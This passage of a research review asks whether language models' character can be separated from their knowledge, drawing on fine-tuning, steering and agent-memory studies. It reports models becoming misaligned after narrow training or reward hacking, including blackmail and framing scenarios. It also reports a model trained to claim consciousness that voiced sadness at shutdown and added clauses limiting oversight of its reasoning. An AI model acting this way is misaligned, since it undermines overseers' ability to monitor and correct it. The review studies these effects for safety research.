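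The researchers measured each change as a fraction of the largest increase in bad conduct that was possible. If *r* is the rate of some bad conduct before training and *r*′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*). A model that went from deceiving in 60% of its answers to deceiving in 80% would score (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, because its rate had risen halfway from 60% to 100%. They measured ability with science questions, school mathematics and a test of following instructions. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

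| Model | Shift towards bad conduct | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
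| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B all behaved considerably worse, while their ability changed by less than two points. This is good evidence that training can change a model's conduct without much loss of ability. The result for Ministral-3-14B is harder to interpret, because the model lost nearly seven points and some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

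After training, seven of the eight models also gave fewer coherent answers, some noticeably and some only slightly, while the eighth barely changed. Domingues and colleagues judged conduct only in coherent answers, so for models such as Qwen3-8B, the answers they judged may have been unrepresentative. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, and another run might have produced different results.

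Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, but this may be due to the training method rather than an unusually stable character. The method adjusts small sets of added weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers it did not reach the part that carries information from one word to another.

False answers are especially ambiguous, because the model may have lost the fact, or may still have it but no longer be disposed to tell the truth. Most of the models in the table began to make things up more often, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that GPT-4o scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers could ask the model to mark someone else's answers, or check whether its activations still differ between true and false statements.

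A model can also learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. They could not save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they trained it in much smaller steps. It kept 97.7% of the skill with 76.5% less misalignment.

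These results resemble a double dissociation, because some models changed their conduct and kept their abilities, while others gained a new ability and kept their conduct. But writing insecure code is closer to a habit than to factual knowledge. The separation also failed for medical advice. Those models became misaligned early in training, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of what they had learned to do.

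### Why a habit spreads

One explanation is that a model already contains many characters from its training text, and narrow training strengthens one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern in a model's activations that researchers at OpenAI labelled a "toxic persona". The pattern grew stronger as they increased the share of incorrect code and health advice in the training data, and it was already stronger at 5%. When they trained misaligned models to behave well again, the pattern's strength broadly followed the models' misalignment scores.

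If this explanation is right, the spread should depend on which character the model is playing during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests this by instructing models to play a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor. Some models learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, while playing one of these roles, and the habit stayed partly confined to that role. The researchers then repeated the training, but first used 8,000 passages from the web to teach the model to write as it normally would while playing the role. Their measure of how confined the habit was to the role fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for the mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the competitor. A habit that a model learns in a role close to its usual character apparently becomes part of that character more easily.

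How far a habit spreads also depends on which layers the training changes. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe answers about one subject, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers about others, such as home repairs. Let *p* be the rate of unsafe answers on the subject of the training and *q* the rate on another subject. Across different models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed one formula:

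Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *a* + *b*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope *b* measures how readily the habit spreads. The slope for medicine and home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If *q* starts at 16% and *p* rises from 50% to 84%, *q* rises to about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and to about 26% with a slope of 0.37.

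Training the last layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects. But flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. Developers may therefore be able to confine some habits, but not others, to one subject.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* that weakening a model's refusals in one area can weaken them in others, so the effect is not limited to training a model on bad examples.

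### A character that comes with harmless facts

Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) that training a model on individually harmless facts about a person can bring out a bad character. Domingues and colleagues count such facts among the training data that can cause emergent misalignment.

Researchers could train a model to give a dead tyrant's favourite composer, home town and pet as its own. Liking a composer is harmless, but the model may connect the answers with the tyrant, whom it learned about in earlier training, and may then begin to answer political questions as he would have. The new training would change which character the model plays while teaching it very little about the tyrant, because it already had that knowledge.

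Facts about the speaker teach a model something about who it is, unlike most facts that researchers implant, such as the false claim that a museum is in Vienna. A model that gives a tyrant's biography as its own has learned facts of this kind, and so perhaps has a model that answers questions the way a political think tank would.

This result fits both views of language models. If character is a separate component, the biographical facts act as a cue that selects a character. If goals follow from beliefs, the model has come to believe it is this person and acts accordingly. Either way, the new character depends on knowledge, because a model that had never read about the tyrant could not take on his politics from the name of his pet. Researchers could test this by removing what the model knows about his rule before training it on the harmless facts.

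### Finding and using a persona direction

The experiments described so far changed a model's character by changing its weights. Researchers can also steer a model while it runs by adding a persona direction to its activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced an automated way to find such directions. Their procedure uses five pairs of instructions and 20 questions (*Steering at the Source*, 2026). In each pair, one instruction brings out a trait, such as flattery, and the other does not. The model answers the questions under both instructions, and the direction, *v*, is the difference between its average activations with and without the trait (*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, 2026).

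Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it, then *v* is (2, 0). To make the model more flattering, the researchers add a positive multiple of *v* to its activations as it writes. Adding 0.5*v* changes activations of (1, 4) to (2, 4). Subtracting 0.5*v* instead gives (0, 4), which should make the model less flattering.

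A direction may have no effect at a low strength and spoil the text at a high one, so *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tests directions for 53 traits at six strengths from 0 to 2.5. It also tests pairs of traits. A direction that works shows that researchers can use it to control a trait, but not that the model stores the trait there.

Steering can also affect how a model reasons. In one example from *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, researchers steered a reasoning model towards the character of an arbiter partway through a problem, and it settled on a solution and stopped reasoning. If it had stopped too early, it could have got the problem wrong without losing any knowledge. So a poor score after steering is hard to interpret unless researchers also check how the model reached its answers.

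### The Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues looked for single traits, such as flattery, while *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary answers minus the average across the roles it had fully played.

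Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end of the axis, and bards and ghosts lie near the other. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Without steering, it said it was a language model developed by Alibaba.

Much of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer two models without this training, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants or other helpful people. This fits the idea that later training mostly selects a character from those a model has already learned from text.

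The selection is not very firm. Models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding, but drifted away from it when a simulated user talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were self-aware. The user's latest message predicted a model's position fairly well. Since the weights stay fixed during a conversation, a model's character must depend partly on its context, as its answers do.

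Drifting also made harmful answers more likely, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model is from its usual character, not how good its values are.

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. Let *h* be the activations at some layer, *v* the axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* the minimum. The position of *h* on the axis is ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, the sum of the products of their matching numbers. At each step, the program replaces *h* with:

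*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Suppose *v* is (1, 0), *τ* is 4 and *h* is (2, 5). The position of *h* along *v* is 2, which is 2 below the minimum, so the formula adds 2 × (1, 0) and gives (4, 5). The second number, which might carry information about the subject of the conversation, stays the same. If *h* were (6, 5), its position would be 6, which is above the minimum, so the formula would change nothing. Ordinary steering would push the model even when it was behaving normally.

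Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 requests that told a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping reduced the number of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Capping caused no overall loss on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

This is some of the clearest evidence that researchers can change a model's character and leave its abilities in place. But the researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test, so the results may be somewhat better than other users would get. Many of the 40% of harmful answers that remained may also have come from something the axis does not measure.

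### The same model in other languages

If a model had a single component for its character, that component would probably work much the same way in every language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* by finding a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

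Two separate estimates of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969. The Spanish axis had a similarity of 0.911 to the English one, but the Swahili axis had only 0.378. Random error does not explain this gap, because two estimates of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. In general, the less a language appears on the web, the less its axis resembled the English one. Chinese was an exception. It is common online, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621, perhaps because Qwen's Chinese developer trained the assistant differently in Chinese.

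Capping thresholds set for English do not work the same way in other languages. In English, the model's ordinary activations are above the minimum on average, so capping leaves them unchanged. In all 30 other languages measured, they are below it on average, so capping would shift them even when the model was answering normally. The shift would be largest in the languages least common on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test how capped models answer, so it is unclear whether this shift would make their answers worse or safer.

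The English axis still worked fairly well for steering. Across nine languages, steering towards the assistant end reduced clearly harmful help from 51% of answers to 23%. When the researchers steered in the opposite direction, each language's own axis produced only about two percentage points more harmful help than the English axis. The model's character therefore seems to have a part that most languages share and other parts that depend on the language.

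### A model trained to say it is conscious

The hardest case to classify is a model that learns a claim about itself and then expresses new wishes. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which an AI says it is conscious and has feelings. They then tested 20 preferences the examples did not mention.

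The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed a dislike of having its reasoning monitored and a desire for memory that lasted between conversations, and it said that AI models deserve moral consideration. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a plan for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It did this openly and otherwise cooperated. The researchers never saw it sabotage a task, even when it said the task conflicted with its preferences.

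Chua and colleagues also trained models to say they were running on a toaster, or that they were not conscious. These models did not show the same broad shift, so the new preferences did not come merely from training a model to make claims about itself. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed in the same direction as GPT-4.1, but less.

On one reading, GPT-4.1's values stayed the same and it only acquired a new belief. It may always have thought that shutting down a conscious AI would be bad, and then come to believe that it was one. A commenter on the researchers' post ran a quick test of this by asking the original GPT-4.1 to rate how good or bad 20 ways of treating a conscious AI would be. It rated lasting memory +3, monitoring of the AI's reasoning −2 and shutting the AI down to free computing power −4. The 20 ratings correlated at 0.77 with the trained model's preferences. The original model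 was also neutral about red teaming, in which people try to provoke an AI into misbehaving, and training produced no clear change in that view.

The commenter used one answer to one prompt, so the exact correlation is uncertain. The match was also imperfect, because the original model described a physical body as good for a conscious AI, but the trained model showed no clear increase in preference for one.

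On the other reading, the training brought out a new character. Stories about conscious machines often describe them as wanting freedom and fearing deletion, so a model that starts to play one may take on the whole set of wishes at once. When the researchers told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences shifted even more than they did after training, which shows that playing a part can produce the pattern. But the instruction also gives the model the belief that it is conscious, at least for that conversation, so the result does not rule out the first reading.

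The model's friendliness is easier to explain on the character reading. GPT-4.1 expressed more empathy towards people after the training, but believing that it is conscious would not settle whether it should resemble the kind conscious machines in fiction or the hostile ones. A defender of the belief reading could reply that the friendliness was GPT-4.1's old character, which the training had left in place.

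One of the researchers suggested training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and then asking it whether it is conscious, which could help decide between the readings. If the preferences follow from a belief that it is conscious, training one of them gives the model little reason to adopt the belief. If the preferences and the belief belong to a single character, training one part might bring out the rest, including the claim to be conscious. Even if the model said it was conscious, the result would not be decisive, because it might have inferred this from its new preferences.

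The belief reading currently explains more of the details, because the original model's opinions predicted most of the new preferences. But the researchers trained the model only to make a claim, and did not establish how deeply it held the belief. On both readings, the model's preferences changed because of what it had learned about conscious AIs from earlier text, and this matters more for the question of where values sit than which reading is correct.

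### How separate a model's character is

The evidence is fairly strong that character and ability are separate in the sense that researchers can change a model's character without greatly reducing its ability. Capping is one example. Another is *When AI Says It Feels*, in which Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models to express feelings and a wish to go on existing, and trained copies of the same models to do the opposite. The two versions described themselves very differently but scored similarly on most tests of ability, although the versions that expressed feelings did slightly worse on TruthfulQA. Ishikawa and colleagues did not compare them with the original models, because they had found that further training usually lowers performance whatever its content. Their results therefore show that the choice of character made little difference to ability, but not that changing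 it left ability intact.

Character also accounts for only part of a model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions along which roles differ explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the answers. A researcher can therefore change much of how a model presents itself without changing most of its internal activity.

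A model's character would be separate from its knowledge in a stronger sense if it worked the same way whatever the model knew. The evidence is against this. A model has to know about a tyrant to imitate him, and GPT-4.1's wishes as a conscious AI resembled the ones it already thought such an AI should have. A model may be more like an actor, who can change parts without forgetting anything but can only play people he knows something about.

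The tests of ability are also too general to show how much knowledge survives. A school mathematics test would not reveal whether a model trained to give reckless medical advice now believed the advice was safe. Seven of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained in this way became less truthful on general questions. A more direct test would be to have these models mark medical students' answers. If a model recommended a dangerous dose to a patient but marked the same dose as wrong in an exam, it would have kept its knowledge and changed only how it used that knowledge.

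## Whether earlier beliefs and stored memories steer a model's later conduct

A belief that has little effect on what a model does today could still affect what it learns in its next round of training. If so, developers could implant good beliefs early to guide the rest of its training. Lasting memory could change how a model acts without further training, because the model would carry earlier conclusions into new tasks.

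### A belief that did not protect a model

Models that learn to exploit the tests used to grade them, a form of reward hacking, can develop emergent misalignment, the broad bad conduct that also follows training on insecure code. Developers can often prevent this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model throughout training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit them but behaves well elsewhere, perhaps because exploiting the tests is no longer a sign of bad character.

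Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a belief could replace the instruction. They generated about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal amount of ordinary text. Then they gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and rewarded it for passing those tests.

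Before the programming stage, the belief seemed secure. The model spoke well of reward hacking, applied the belief to related tasks and defended it in debate. It also judged examples of its own reward hacking more favourably than the original model did. Most of these checks were adapted from those Slocum and colleagues used to measure belief depth.

The rewards nevertheless made the model broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures of bad conduct into one score, eight from long conversations with an automated auditor and two from scenarios in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. If the documents had no effect, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores about 0.8% of the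 time (1 in 126). Models that had the inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to exploit the tests.

The documents therefore seem to have made the outcome worse. The documents alone increased bad conduct in the blackmail scenario, so part of the gap existed before the programming stage. But the two groups still differed when the researchers left that scenario out. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between reward hacking and misalignment that the model had already learned from its original training text.

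A second experiment showed that documents can steer what a model learns later. The researchers trained the same original model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Neither these documents nor the programming rewards alone made much difference to how often the model gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgements. But a model trained on the documents that then learned to exploit tests gave such reasons much more often.

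Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. Their original model had no strong association between reward hacking and consequentialism, but it had probably been trained on a lot of text that linked cheating with bad character. However, the two experiments also differed in aim, since one set of documents was meant to bring out a trait and the other to prevent one. To separate these explanations, researchers could teach an invented association to one model with few documents and to another with many, then try to break it in both with the same number of new documents. If only the weaker association broke, the strength of the old association would be the obstacle.

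The experiment is also evidence against the simplest version of the view that goals follow from beliefs. Reward hacking was acceptable according to the model's answers, but learning to do it changed the model as if reward hacking were wrong. What a model learns from rewards may depend on associations that don't appear in its stated beliefs.

### When implanted values last

Developers can also implant values by midtraining, which is training on documents after a model's first training on text and before its training as an assistant. The effects last best when the documents answer a question that the assistant training leaves open.

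Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed this with an invented world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and another described clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on one set or the other, using 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each copy then had general training as an assistant and saw 8,192 example decisions in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

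The researchers then repeated the last stage, but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only those 164 showed which motive to follow.

The few conflicting examples seem to have changed how much weight the charter model gave to money. Before, it chose the charter's crew about equally often no matter how much more that crew cost. Afterwards, it chose that crew less often as the extra cost rose. Yet in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

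Values also carried over poorly to situations that the examples did not cover. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them. A similar weakness appeared outside values, in a test with an invented programming language. Models that had read about eight of its rules and practised four used the other four less as practice went on.

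The effect of the charter documents also depends on the method of later training. In a version of Gemma 4, they increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from example decisions, but by only 8 points when it learned from rewards without reasoning before it answered. A version that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew.

Chloe Li and colleagues reported more hopeful results in 2026 with Model Spec Midtraining, which trains a model on documents about the values behind its rules before showing it examples of them. In one experiment, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to pro-American values or to a concern for affordability. The researchers then used examples to train the model to like cream cheese, and checked whether it also adopted the linked value.

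Baines and colleagues repeated this with six models. They point out that documents about American values might make a model more pro-American even if it never learned to like the cheese. To allow for this, they calculated:

(*A* − *B*) − (*C* − *D*)

Here *A* is how strongly the model expresses the value after both the documents and the cheese examples, *B* after the examples alone, *C* after the documents alone and *D* after neither. If the four scores were 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the documents would add 0.3 with the examples and 0.1 without them, so the result would be 0.2. A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from the examples. The result was clearly positive in six of the 12 comparisons, barely positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Mistral Nemo had the strongest effect for affordability (0.199) and almost none for American values (0.010).

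In a more practical test of the same method, models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, had opportunities to misbehave. After training on the documents and good examples, Qwen2.5-32B had a misconduct rate of 0.06. When bad examples replaced 2% of the good ones, the rate rose to 0.31, compared with 0.65 for a model that had not read the documents. At 20%, it reached 0.67, the same as before any of this training. At every share of bad examples the researchers tried, a model that had read the documents misbehaved less than one that had not, but the bad examples still raised its misconduct rate substantially.

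Later training can also weaken implanted values without contradicting them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on questions with compassionate answers. The first copy scored 76.8% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the second scored 40.4%. They then trained both copies on questions and answers unrelated to animals. After 2,500 of these, the first copy's score had fallen to 47.9%, while the second's was 41.7%. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

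The comparison exaggerates the initial advantage of documents, because the first copy learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second from only about 190,000. The scores also depend on skill at answering questions, which is probably why the second copy improved without learning anything more about animals. Still, the first copy lost almost 30 points, so its compassion was fragile. The charter model's motive had survived 100 million tokens of general assistant training, perhaps because that model read far more documents and the researchers adjusted all its weights, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh adjusted only a small set of added weights. In a separate experiment, their animal documents also increased compassion towards people, and the effect remained after ordinary training.

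*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues for acting even earlier, on the grounds that models tend to revert to what they learned in their first training. Models trained on its documents, which portrayed AIs behaving well or badly, chose similar conduct in multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2026), tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained with rewards to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

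On questions closely related to the documents, the three copies differed in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about misconduct may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in the stories behaved well or badly. If so, the documents drew the model's attention to good conduct without making the model prefer it.

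### Models without memory

Like a person with severe anterograde amnesia, a plain chat model cannot recall past conversations, but the two have little else in common. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome came to like a man whose good deeds they had forgotten, while a model with fixed weights and no saved notes cannot carry even a liking from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, the model can usually draw on every word so far, whereas patients with severe amnesia lose track of events in minutes. Some patients also describe themselves as they were before their illness. A model without memory can't become outdated in this way, because its character starts from the same point every time.

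In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) uses the comparison with amnesia to predict that companies will give their models memory. A worker with severe anterograde amnesia could follow written instructions but would never learn the common mistakes of the job, so few employers would want one. The same limitation makes models less useful, so companies have a strong incentive to remove it.

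Most of what a model remembers will be harmless, such as which folder to put a report in, but Herd argues that some conclusions will change how the model applies its goals. Suppose developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, and the model concludes that some animals or AIs are people too. If it saves that conclusion, it will apply its old values to a larger group in every later task. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

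One could object that only a belief has changed in this example, not the model's values, as when someone takes an umbrella because rain is forecast. Herd's claim is about how goals work in practice, and the difference may hardly matter to people affected by the model's conduct. It does matter for identifying which parts of a mind carry its values, because if only a belief has changed, correcting it should restore the old conduct.

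Herd also expects that a model that reflects on its goals and remembers its conclusions might gradually make those goals more coherent, for better or worse. He doubts that developers can easily block such conclusions without also blocking useful learning. His evidence in 2025 was anecdotal and included reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He called for experiments.

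### Agents that keep notes

At that time, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes one step in that direction, OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's persona in one file and its long-term memories in another, and lets agents change their own configuration. Researchers already treat such changes as a possible source of instability. In the study *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers denied agents permission to edit their persona files to try to stop the agents' personalities from drifting.

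Saved notes can change what an agent does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's personality, such as thrift or impatience, and then set them professional tasks where those traits should not have mattered. Across 105 scenarios, the models chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the notes were neutral. An agent with a note about thrift might, for example, skimp on a backup that a hospital needs. It could still be trying to serve the user as faithfully as before, but be mistaken about what the user wants.

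Notes about a user also affect the reasons that models give. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports shifts of about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations in the reasoning that models wrote out when giving open-ended advice. The results come from single replies, so they do not show whether the shifts build up over time.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave Qwen3-Coder-480B a set of strategies drawn from its own past tasks and then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell by 45%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights had not changed. The strategies may have made the model more inclined to finish tasks, or they may have weakened its refusals simply by filling its context with examples of completed work. Replacing them with an equal amount of unrelated text would help distinguish these possibilities.

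In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether a change in an agent's conduct persists after its original self-description is restored. Tallam first gave GPT-4.1 mini a description instructing it to be careful and open about uncertainty, then edited the description to make it brief and decisive. With the edited version, the agent saved notes from conversations with users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the notes. Another model scored the agent's decisiveness on five difficult tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited description and notes, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase (3.4 of 5.0 points) remained.

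The disposition seems to have persisted after the instruction behind it was gone, but the notes also recorded that users wanted quick, confident answers, so an agent that cared only about pleasing users would have had reason to keep giving such answers. Tallam did not test the original description with notes from users who preferred caution, which would have shown how much the agent's behavior depended on what users wanted.

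In a second experiment, Tallam used 50 general technical questions and answers as the memory, and measured how far the wording and meaning of each answer moved from the original. After the restoration, about 78% of the change in meaning remained in GPT-4o mini and 80% in Claude Haiku 4.5. But this may simply be because the short notes led the models to write short answers. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration. Tallam also compared each original answer with itself, which gives a change of zero, so the experiment does not show how much two ordinary answers to the same question would differ.

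A closer test of Herd's prediction would let agents revise their own values. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they competed for water. Each agent had a fixed description of its original values and a copy that it could edit. Once an agent had gathered enough important memories, it saw both and decided whether to revise the copy. In three short runs, only eight of the 75 agents revised theirs. In a longer set of nine runs, agents added 111 moral limits to their descriptions, 27 of which concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

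The revisions may have had little to do with the agents' experiences. Showing an agent two versions of itself and asking whether it has changed may prompt it to tell a story of moral growth, and the content of that story may come from Claude's training. Many agents also died before they could reflect. Ng and colleagues measured what the agents wrote about themselves, and they note that this is not evidence that the agents' conduct or values had changed.

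Memories can also change while an agent stores them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that as models repeatedly summarised and combined their notes, the notes increasingly recorded plans as events that had already happened. Replacing a correct note with a distorted one raised the failure rate on later tasks by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. An agent could therefore begin to act differently because its record was wrong, even though its priorities had not changed.

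Long periods of work do not by themselves make agents stop pursuing their goals. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents built browser games, and between 96% and 100% of their work served the task they had been given. On large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan less closely towards the end, but nearly all the departures served the same goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), however, many agents gave way to pressure from the context they had inherited. Neither result shows what happens to an agent that keeps its memories from one project to the next.

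None of these experiments followed an agent through months of ordinary work and then measured its priorities on unrelated decisions. Such a study could assign two copies of an agent to different employers, then give both the same decisions to make on matters unrelated to either job. If the copies chose differently, researchers could give each one the relevant facts from the other's notes to test whether the difference came from information. Deleting the notes would be less informative, because a model with fixed weights would then return to its original state no matter what had changed. A new disposition could outlast the notes only if developers also trained the weights on the agent's experience, which Herd lists as another way to give a model memory.

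## What a lesion or an edit can show about where values are stored

A value can depend on a part of a mind without being stored there, just as a radio needs its power lead to play music that isn't in the lead. So when an injury or an edit changes what a person or a model values, the values may not have been in the part that changed. A value that survives may still have been stored in the damaged part, because the damage may have been incomplete or the person may have found another way to reach the same choice.

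### One ability lost, another spared

Most of the evidence from amnesia is a single dissociation, in which patients lose their memory of events but keep their likings or their picture of themselves. In *Double Dissociation*, Martin Davies explains why this pattern proves little by itself, using the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each, because rare words are harder to read and damage to a single system could affect them more.

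Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome preferred a man whose good deeds they could not describe, perhaps because recalling an event is harder than liking someone. Suppose both abilities use the same memory, but describing the deeds requires at least half of it and forming a preference requires only a tenth. A patient with a fifth of the memory left would prefer the good man and recall nothing about him, even if the brain had no separate memory for feelings. Researchers could check this by making the two tests equally hard. They could ask which of the two men had saved a life, rather than what each had done, so that a guess would be right half the time, as it is in the preference test.

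A hard task can also make a value look lost. K.C. did badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, probably because of his impaired memory and not because he had become reckless. Gao and colleagues describe a second gambling test that did not require him to remember earlier cards. A computer dealt up to five cards one at a time, and he could stop it whenever he liked. Stopping early brought a bigger prize but a smaller chance of holding the winning card. On this test, K.C. was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk.

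### What the reverse case adds

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that researchers also need a patient with the opposite pattern and an injury in a different place. Davies gives the example of Henry Molaison, who could repeat six digits but could not keep new memories. Researchers at the time thought that everything entered long-term memory through short-term memory, so Molaison might only have lost the last stage. A later patient, known as K.F., could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally, which Shallice at first thought was "theoretically impossible".

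The two patients' scores have to cross in the right way, however. These invented scores look like a double dissociation, because each patient does better on a different test:

| | Reading test | Drawing test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with 40% damage | 95 | 60 |
| Patient with 85% damage | 5 | 15 |

Damage to a single system could leave one patient better at reading than drawing and another better at drawing than reading. Suppose drawing gets steadily worse as the damage increases, while reading withstands moderate damage and then collapses. The first patient could then simply have less damage than the second. Ruling this out requires each patient to do better than the other on one of the tests.

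*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that differences in how much of a single system is left cannot alone explain why Ann reads better than Bob while Bob draws better than Ann. Let *p* be how much of the system a person has left, and let their reading and drawing scores be *f*(*p*) and *g*(*p*), neither of which falls as *p* rises. Ann's better reading would mean that she has more of the system left than Bob, while his better drawing would mean that he has more left than her. Both cannot be true, so something besides *p* must affect the scores.

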